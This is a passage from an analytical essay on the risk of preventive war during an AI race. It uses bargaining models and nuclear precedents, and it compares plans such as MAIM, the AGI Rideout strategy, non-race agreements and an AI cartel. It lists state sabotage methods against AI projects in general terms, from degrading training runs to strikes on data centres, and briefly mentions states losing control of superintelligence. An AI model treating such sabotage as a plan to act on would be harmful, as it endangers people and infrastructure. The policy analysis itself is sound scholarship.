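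A rival could also try something smaller than war, such as a cyberattack on a training run, sabotage of a power line, assassinations or missile strikes on data centres. Suppose a raid has a probability *s* of stopping the shift for good, so that the rival keeps its old bargaining position, worth 0.4. The raid then adds 0.9 × 0.4 × *s* = 0.36*s* to the rival's prospects. If *s* is 0.25, the gain is 0.09. With nuclear war again counted as a loss of 3, the raid is worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance of nuclear war at under 3 percent. Leaders might well judge the risk to be that low for a deniable cyberattack, but they are unlikely to do so for a missile strike on Texas.

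Stopping the shift for good would also be difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A raid that delays the holder by six months may be worthwhile if the rival can use the time to catch up, but otherwise it postpones the problem and gives the holder a reason to retaliate. Threats to retaliate in kind might not deter such a raid because, as Mueller notes, a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for greater damage to the leader's.

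Fearon describes two ways out of the commitment problem. First, if the weaker state could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack now. A secure second-strike capability largely achieves this for a nuclear power. So does automated retaliation, which helps explain its appeal despite the risk of accidents. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter for this purpose, though Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether it ever fully deployed the system.

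Second, the rising state can give up some of its new strength, or let the other side gain something in return. European powers once did this with territory and called it compensation. Today, the holder could let its rival build more missiles and not build more interceptors in response. The holder would lose part of its advantage, but possibly less than it would lose in a war.

A promise alone is much less credible. Patell and Guest explain that penalties for breaking it that look large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had the capability. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited.

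### How sure the rival would have to be

So far we have assumed the rival knows that the balance will shift. In reality it would have to guess, and if war would do little damage, it would not need to be very confident to start one.

Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the shift is real. If it is real, waiting is worth 0.10, as before. If it is not, the rival keeps its even chance of winning, and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. On average, waiting is therefore worth 0.46 − 0.36*q*. Attacking is worth 0.40 either way, so attacking is better than waiting once *q* exceeds 0.06/0.36, or one in six.

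A rival that thought the danger was probably imaginary could therefore still have reason to attack. But the threshold is sensitive to how the holder behaves:

| Assumption about the holder | Probability of a real shift that makes a cheap attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Concedes nothing this year and splits the disputed goods evenly, then bargains hard | About 3% |
| Concedes everything this year, then bargains hard | About 17% |
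| Concedes everything this year and leaves the rival all the benefits of peace later | About 67% |

If the loss from war is 0.6, even certainty does not justify an attack in any of these cases. Generosity makes a large difference only if the loss from war is small, so it would matter most to a rival that thought it could attack without nuclear retaliation.

Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. If the rival gives each an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the combined probability is one in eight, which is below the one-in-six threshold for attacking. If it raises each estimate to 60 percent, the combined probability is 22 percent, which is above the threshold, and attacking becomes the better choice. Because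 small changes in belief can change the decision, a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent an attack, even if the holder cannot prove its good intentions beyond doubt.

A rival might also expect the holder's advantage to be temporary. In the case where war does little damage, if the rival's chances collapse for one year and then recover fully, waiting is worth 0.42 and the rival waits. If they take two years to recover, waiting is worth 0.39 and the rival attacks, though the margin is small. A temporary lead also gives the holder a reason to attack, because it becomes the declining state as its rival catches up.

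### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice when an enemy was building nuclear weapons. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little in return. Most of what Israel wanted to destroy was in one building. In the model's terms, Israel could expect to lose far more by waiting than by attacking, so the raid is one of the clearest cases in the theory's favour. But the danger continued after the raid, because Iraq started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

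The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked American attack. China tested one the next month. American officials had studied the likely effects and concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much. They also worried about the political consequences of attacking. In the model, a small shift in power and the substantial drawbacks of attacking can explain the decision, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

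The Soviet Union faced a harder version of the choice in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese forces on the border. By then China had a few nuclear weapons. Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including a uranium enrichment plant deep under a mountain at Fordow. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. Both attackers evidently thought they could withstand Iran's response. But the bombing left international inspectors unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, so even after a successful raid the attackers could not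 be sure how much of the programme remained.

Israel and the United States attacked countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refrained from attacking one that perhaps could. This fits the model only loosely, because nobody measured the costs or the expected shift beforehand, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that explain whatever happened. There are also very few cases to test the model against.

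An AI programme would be a worse target than Osirak in most respects. The leading programmes belong to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and their data centres are numerous and also serve ordinary businesses. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. An attack would also be harder to time. A first nuclear test is an obvious deadline, but IAPS points out that AI has no clear equivalent, and that the leader could expand its computing power gradually without giving its rival a clear moment to act.

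Mueller's example of Japan in 1941 is a warning against relying too heavily on these obstacles. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger country because they thought accepting the status quo would be worse, and the war was a disaster for them. The simple model sets the value of waiting no lower than zero, so it cannot represent leaders who see peaceful decline as worse than a likely defeat. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel much as Japan's did if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

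### What leaders believe

The rival acts on its own estimates, which could be very wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching or what it will do. A rival could therefore ignore a real threat or just as easily attack over an imaginary one.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined three scenarios for preventive attack in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. One possible reason in their model is that a state that already has AGI is at its strongest and expects to weaken as others catch up, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly must attack an opponent whose new powers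 may still be hypothetical.

Others are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states act rationally to survive, then the United States has a reason to race and China has an equally strong reason to stop the United States. To be consistent, someone who urges a race because superintelligence would be decisive should not assume that the losing state will do nothing. The argument is much weaker if AGI will not defeat nuclear deterrence, as Fearon argues in his later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

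In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese action will delay American AI by at least six months, for a combined probability of 42 percent. His estimate includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, so it contradicts Burdette and Demelash less sharply than it seems to. He thinks these methods are far more likely than missile strikes, so the most likely form of attack is probably one that neither side would call a war.

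Many leaders may not take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Interviews by Pruet and colleagues partly support this. One national security expert told them the problem was "a visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The second claim is badly out of date, but an official who formed an opinion of AI in 2023 may still believe something like it.

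Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the RAND findings as showing that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He asks whether it is better to explain the technology's potential fully to policymakers or mostly to avoid the subject. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it because bold claims attract investment.

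Keeping rival leaders uninformed would be a poor solution, because late alarm could be more dangerous than early concern. A rival that starts worrying five years before the capability is ready can build submarines, bury its communications and negotiate, but one that starts five months before has time for little except dispersing its forces, delegating launch authority or attacking. Disbelief lowers the risk of war while it lasts, but it leaves less time for safer responses.

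Even leaders who pay attention could misjudge the balance of power, since each side has reasons to conceal what it can do. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they would win a war with Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. These estimates add up to well over 100 percent, so at least one was too high. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have taken Japan's word for it, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. Russia therefore refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

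A holder with a secret AI capability would be in much the same position as Japan, because proving its strength would help the rival to counter it. The rival could equally overestimate the holder. A holder that was years from a working weapon could not easily prove this, because the rival would suspect it of hiding the real programme. Sarah Kreps, in her volume, regards this ambiguous period before AGI arrives as the main source of danger.

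## Comparing plans to keep the transition stable

Governments that want to get through this ambiguous period without a war have three broad options. They can threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, prepare to withstand whatever the other side builds, or agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now. They could combine these options, but some parts conflict. For example, if a state buries its data centres to protect them, its rival can no longer sabotage them and so has more to fear.

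### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the ground that no government has much reason to bid for AI dominance if it expects rivals to disable the project first. The methods of sabotage become more drastic at each step:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
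3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. In an extreme case, the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to say in advance which projects they would not tolerate, and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, could later replace some of the spying. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM has to hold only "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

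The name MAIM, short for mutual assured AI malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because it was dangerous, without waiting for an attack, so the state would not need to identify an attacker or survive a first strike.

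The reply is right about the saboteur, but the victim still needs to know who attacked it. A state that can hide its part in an attack has less to fear from carrying it out, which makes the threat more believable. The victim might also blame the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is good evidence that states can sabotage AI projects, but weak evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. The same essay reports that most frontier companies are planning for fully automated AI research, which the threat should discourage. States may already be sabotaging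 projects in secret, since outsiders could easily mistake a spoiled training run for an ordinary failure.

### Whether the threat would work

A rival has to find and understand a project before it can decide whether to attack. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide future projects underground or spread them over many sites. Even if a project is visible, foreign governments may misjudge what its models can do. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that a sudden jump in capability could surprise governments.

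Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race itself. They argue that spy agencies would watch rival AI projects, and frightened governments would consider attacking them, even if no one had proposed MAIM. That is fair, but a policy of acting on such intelligence makes errors in it more dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. To tell the difference, a state would need an informer, a hacked network or an agreed inspection.

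States also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. A developer could advance in small steps, none of them as obvious a trigger as a missile launch, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at an *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists people. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

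The comparison with the power grid makes detection look easier than it would be, because everyone would notice a national blackout. A company could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and only people with access to its internal records, such as METR had at Anthropic, would know how much it had handed over. A foreign government trying to identify the moment of full autonomy would have much less information.

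MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that the plan also depends on AI progress passing through some stage that other states can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier threshold if a recursion turned out to be faster.

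Suppose a rival needs six weeks to notice a recursion, two to confirm it and two to act. Its attack would come 42 weeks before the end of a year-long recursion, but a month after the end of a six-week one. An earlier threshold, such as a limit on the size of a data centre, would give more warning but would also cover many harmless projects, which a government would find harder to justify attacking.

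The damage would also have to last. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, so China would have to destroy roughly 86 percent of American capacity to bring the two countries level. Destroying far less capacity could delay a single project, but the United States would still have most of its advantage when the project resumed. A commenter on their article who defended MAIM suggested counting model theft as a kind of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap. For a state with few chips, theft might also work better than destruction, though only for a time.

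Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that developers could protect themselves by hardening their sites. Burying a frontier data centre would take years longer and cost enormously more than building an ordinary one, and a rival could attack before it was ready. Once it was running, insiders or an attack on the power supply could still stop it. A hidden or invulnerable project is therefore unlikely in the next few years, but the United States doesn't need one if it has too many ordinary data centres to destroy.

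Finally, the other side has to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might therefore assume that China was bluffing. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity today, and most governments would find bombing a data centre outrageous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive".

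Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits an attempt to dominate the world, and that a state threatening sabotage would be defending itself. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change as they expect, but nuclear deterrence took years of crises and negotiations to become familiar, and some forecasts leave only months before AI can replace the best human AI researchers. For now, only threats of spying and quiet sabotage are easy to believe.

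### Why a state might race anyway

Even a believable threat might fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack never comes or does little harm. Abecassis likewise doubts that sabotage would hurt enough to stop a determined state.

The strength of this objection depends on what the state may do instead of racing. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the state, and it loses 10 by trying, whether or not it wins. If the chance of successful sabotage is *m*, racing is worth 100(1 − *m*) − 10. If the state's only alternative is to abandon advanced AI, and doing so is worth 0, it will race if *m* is below 90 percent. But if it can continue with slower, less threatening AI development worth 50, it will race only if *m* is below 40 percent.

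A threat against all advanced AI would therefore have to be almost certain to succeed, while a threat against one dangerous method could work with fairly poor odds. Hendrycks and Khoja favour the second kind. They would tie the threat to recursion and allow less risky research, which is the best answer to the objection. This also makes it more important to recognise a recursion, because permitted and forbidden work might take place in the same building.

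They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state determined to race. That state would learn from small acts of sabotage how alarmed its rivals were. If it responded by hardening its sites and refusing to talk, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. But a government might mistake a warning attack for the start of a war. Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and hide how far its research has got. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on thresholds. If both sides chose it, each would know less about the other and have more reason to expect the worst.

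### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

A state that expects to lead in AI also has to consider how to avoid becoming a target. Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues groups the state's options under three headings: protect, threaten and reassure.

The state can protect itself by intercepting attacks, hiding and hardening important sites, and having enough spares, perhaps in allied countries, that no single loss is crippling. It pays for most of this in advance, and the attacker can still choose whichever weak point remains. Mueller adds that defences deter only if attacking costs something. If success would be worth 1,000 times the cost of a cyberattack, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success below 0.1 percent to make the attempt not worthwhile. A missile strike is so expensive and dangerous that much weaker defences could discourage it.

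The state could also destroy the rival's means of attack first. Mueller treats this as a form of protection, but between the United States and China it could easily start the war that the policy was meant to prevent.

Threats of retaliation may cost less, since the United States already has the armed forces to carry them out. They work best against large, obvious attacks. A country couldn't bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might carry out a subtle cyberattack or an assassination without leaving proof. A government can make its threats more credible by announcing exactly what would trigger them, though its opponent can then do anything just short of those triggers.

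Mueller notes that a government could also place data centres near civilians, so that an attack on the centres would be more likely to escalate. A state that wants to deter all sabotage benefits if even a small attack looks dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites because they want sabotage to remain limited. A government that combined advice from both plans would therefore be pursuing conflicting aims.

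The third approach makes peace more attractive. Options include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about AI research, and leaving some American infrastructure vulnerable. Reputations change slowly, and Mueller expects foreign governments to judge a country by its actions when they conflict with its words. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. A single large concession at the start would give the recipient little reason to keep its side of the bargain.

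Some measures help under all three headings. The ability to trace covert attacks makes retaliation more credible and threatens nobody. Backup power supplies and spare computing capacity cost money, but they protect a country without adding much to its ability to attack others. These are among the safest investments for a government that has not chosen a wider strategy.

### Riding out the transition

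RAND's main alternative to racing or sabotage is based on protection. In nuclear strategy, a state that *rides out* an attack absorbs the first blow and can still respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The goal is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead and to keep the country's later options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

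*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review, describes the plan in more detail. A National Intelligence Center for AI would look for dangerous military uses of the technology, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly. The plan rejects attacking AI infrastructure, which MAIM allows.

Its success depends on speed. In the earlier example of orbital interceptors from automated factories, the rival had no counter to the weapon for 15 months, partly because its decoys took a year to build. If an agency had prepared the decoy programme in advance and could finish it in three months, that gap would shrink to six months. If the decoys needed no advanced AI and work on them began when the holder started building the weapon, they would be ready six months before it.

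The review objects that if AI keeps improving itself, the lead might grow so fast that each new countermeasure would arrive after the weapon it was meant to stop had become obsolete. A country that survived the first shock might then only postpone its defeat. The objection is more serious for cyberattacks than for interceptors and underwater drones, which take time to manufacture.

The review also finds a contradiction in the plan. Rideout's supporters criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but they rely on intelligence agencies to spot dangerous weapons. These tasks differ more than the review acknowledges. A constellation of interceptors is visible from the ground, while progress inside a laboratory may leave no sign. The plan is again weakest against cyberweapons, which an agency might not discover before they are first used.

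The plan's cost is also disputed. According to the review, the plan is billed as "relatively low-cost" but includes new agencies, hardened infrastructure and spare capacity, all of which might slow American innovation. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could instead let a country that falls behind early pull ahead later. Who is right depends on how long the race lasts, since spare capacity would be well worth its cost over 20 years but not if the race were decided in a few months.

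A bigger gap in Rideout is that it protects only the United States. The earlier models suggest that the most dangerous moment comes when the weaker side fears losing its deterrent, and more resilient American data centres would not make Chinese submarines safer. Beijing might even take the hardening as preparation for a breakout, a risk raised in the review. The plan would stabilise the transition much better if China adopted it too, and if the United States let it do so without building new weapons to defeat each countermeasure. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* comes closer because it combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides.

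### Agreeing not to race

If superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the state that built it first, both sides should prefer an agreement to stop. Many advocates of racing think such an agreement is impossible because each side would cheat. They see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the other does.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes one of them for illustration.

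| This side | Other side | Payoff in the trust dilemma | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement is entirely about the second row. Katzke and Futerman give a lone racer only 2 because it could provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or hand so much power to a few people that its own political system collapses. Someone who thinks a lone racer would probably end up safely ruling the world would choose a number above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

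In the trust dilemma, holding back can be the better choice for one side even if it isn't sure the other will do the same. If the other side holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

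That conclusion depends on the numbers. If racing alone is worth 9, each side needs to be more than 50 percent sure of the other. The score for being dominated matters just as much. The table sets it at 0, barely worse than the 1 for a race between both sides. If a government rates domination at −20 and keeps the table's other numbers, it needs to be about 72 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman describe being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case for any state, so the higher figure may fit their own assumptions better unless a mutual race is nearly as bad.

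They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision without anyone becoming more altruistic.

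Outcomes in other models also depend on shared danger. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which the race could play out as a prisoner's dilemma. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) extends a series of such games to include risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Evidence about how likely developers are to lose control of advanced AI would therefore help settle the argument more than further work on the games.

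### Checking an agreement

Arms control often fails because inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating without learning how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, and both are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to examine a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's army.

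Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would have few ties to the rest of the economy. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supply further evidence.

The exception looks doubtful. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so the dangerous project would probably be part of an ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms could make the training runs much smaller. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a training run that needs 600 units of computation today will need 100 next year and fewer than three in three years. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would have to cut its limit to a sixth every year, or restrict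 research into algorithms, which is much harder to inspect.

The same writers disagree about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the members of a moratorium be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Katzke and Futerman think fear of restarting the race would usually be enough to deter violations. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and they regard MAIM as a way to reach such a halt. A strict treaty would in practice resemble MAIM with better information, since someone would still have to threaten violators.

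Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious agreement, in which an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI easier to recognise without restricting AI research. Members could require weapons to carry digital watermarks, run on special hardware or keep records of how they reach decisions. Auditors would check compliance, and members would refuse to share advanced military AI with countries that rejected the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, similarly kept sensitive technology from India until granting it an exemption in 2008.

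Past policies have made weapons easier to recognise, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, outsiders could tell them apart because the missiles were in underground silos that protected them from attack, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground to carry heavier loads.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments, which are large buyers of AI, could also require the cartel's standards in their contracts.

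But Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can work only if reaching AGI first gives no state a massive advantage and nobody can keep a smaller advantage secret for long. Otherwise the reward for cheating is too large. Those conditions rule out a decisive superweapon, so although the cartel could calm an arms race in drones or missiles, it would offer little protection against a state close to building one.

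### Whether the leader would sign

All these games treat the two sides as equals. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in models and hardware, and would benefit from an agreement that slowed everyone else while China sped up. A freeze that both sides respected would preserve the American lead. The objection is therefore strongest if China could cheat without detection, or if the agreement limited new models but let countries that are behind catch up with existing ones.

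A leading state might refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10, as in the table, and victory at 15. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning safely and a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth 0, racing is worth 12 and it refuses to sign. If it puts its chance of winning safely at 60 percent, racing is worth 9 and it signs. Better inspections would not change its decision in the first case, because it already trusts its rival to comply. Wildeford and Delaney raise this possibility, noting that the United States may not want to give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. A leading state can change its mind later, but by then its rival may have less reason to believe it. The United States changed its mind to some extent when it offered in the Baruch Plan to give up its atomic monopoly on certain conditions.

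The speed of AI progress affects every plan. If superintelligence takes many years to build and longer to turn into weapons, countermeasures can probably keep up and states have time to negotiate. If it takes a few weeks, sabotage and new defences would come too late, and only an agreement already in force could help. Governments would have to accept that agreement before they had seen the danger, when they are least likely to do so. Resilience is worth having in either case, provided the rival can also keep its deterrent safe.

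| Plan | What states must be able to see | Time needed | Trust needed | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Whether a rival's AI is doing research with full autonomy | Enough to detect, confirm and disrupt a recursion | Little at first, though each side must believe the other's threats and limits | Projects move out of sight, or sabotage leads to heavier retaliation |
| AGI Rideout | New weapons, soon after work on them begins | Enough to field a countermeasure before the weapon is ready | Little, but the rival must not mistake resilience for preparation to attack | The delay between new weapons and countermeasures grows |
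| Agreement not to build superintelligence | Large training runs, and increasingly smaller ones | Enough to negotiate and set up inspections before anyone is close | Moderate to high, depending on how bad domination would be | Inspectors find undeclared data centres, or the leader refuses to sign |
| AI cartel | Which weapons use AI, and whether they meet the standards | Years, with no sudden breakthrough | Moderate, among a small group of states and companies | A member gains a large secret advantage |

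## Predicting what the holder does with its advantage

If these plans fail and no rival attacks in time, the holder's leaders will have a working capability and will have to decide how to use it. They have five broad choices:

- *Conquer.* Occupy the rival or replace its government.
- *Disarm.* Destroy the rival's nuclear forces or AI industry, and otherwise leave the country alone.
- *Coerce.* Threaten force to make the rival give something up.
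- *Settle.* Offer to limit the capability or share its benefits in return for lasting commitments.
- *Hold back.* Keep the capability and make no new demands.

Conquest is the most demanding option, because the holder would have to govern a hostile country for years. Disarming a rival could take a single day, but almost everything would have to go right. Coercion can work if the rival merely believes that refusing would be worse than complying. Holding back takes no effort, but a rival can't easily tell whether the holder has decided not to attack or is still preparing to.

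An ultimatum can also lead to a strike, since a holder whose ultimatum fails has to strike or back down. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. Taking control would require only a single demand backed by a credible threat, not conquest. They treat turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate problem the government would still have to solve, and they rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

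### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is the period from July 1945, when the United States first tested a nuclear weapon, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union did. The American stockpile was tiny for most of that time. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

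| Year | Weapons, official count | Total explosive power, kilotons | Weapons, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

The official count is probably better, because the department took it from the government's own records. In both series, the United States had at most a few dozen weapons until 1948.

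American officers nevertheless seriously considered attacking before the monopoly ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea to theories of air power, which held that nobody could stop every bomber, so the surest defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that the United States must be ready to take the offensive before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military commanders, sent the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs bracketed for his careful consideration. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal drew attention to a proposed law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

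Truman never adopted the policy. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Many people outside the White House disagreed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists generals, newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who favoured using or threatening force. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to destroy Soviet nuclear facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy.

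Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards the commandant of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, lost his post for recommending one in an interview. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had silenced official discussion, but ordinary Americans kept talking about preventive war because they now feared atomic attack.

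Fear seems to have been a stronger motive than opportunity, so a holder with a comfortable lead may be less dangerous than one that sees its lead disappearing. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a strike after that test, but Eisenhower was already president.

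### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States also tried to reach a settlement. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal drafted the first version of its offer with a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts doubted that inspections alone could work. They wanted an international authority to own all the raw materials for atomic energy and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

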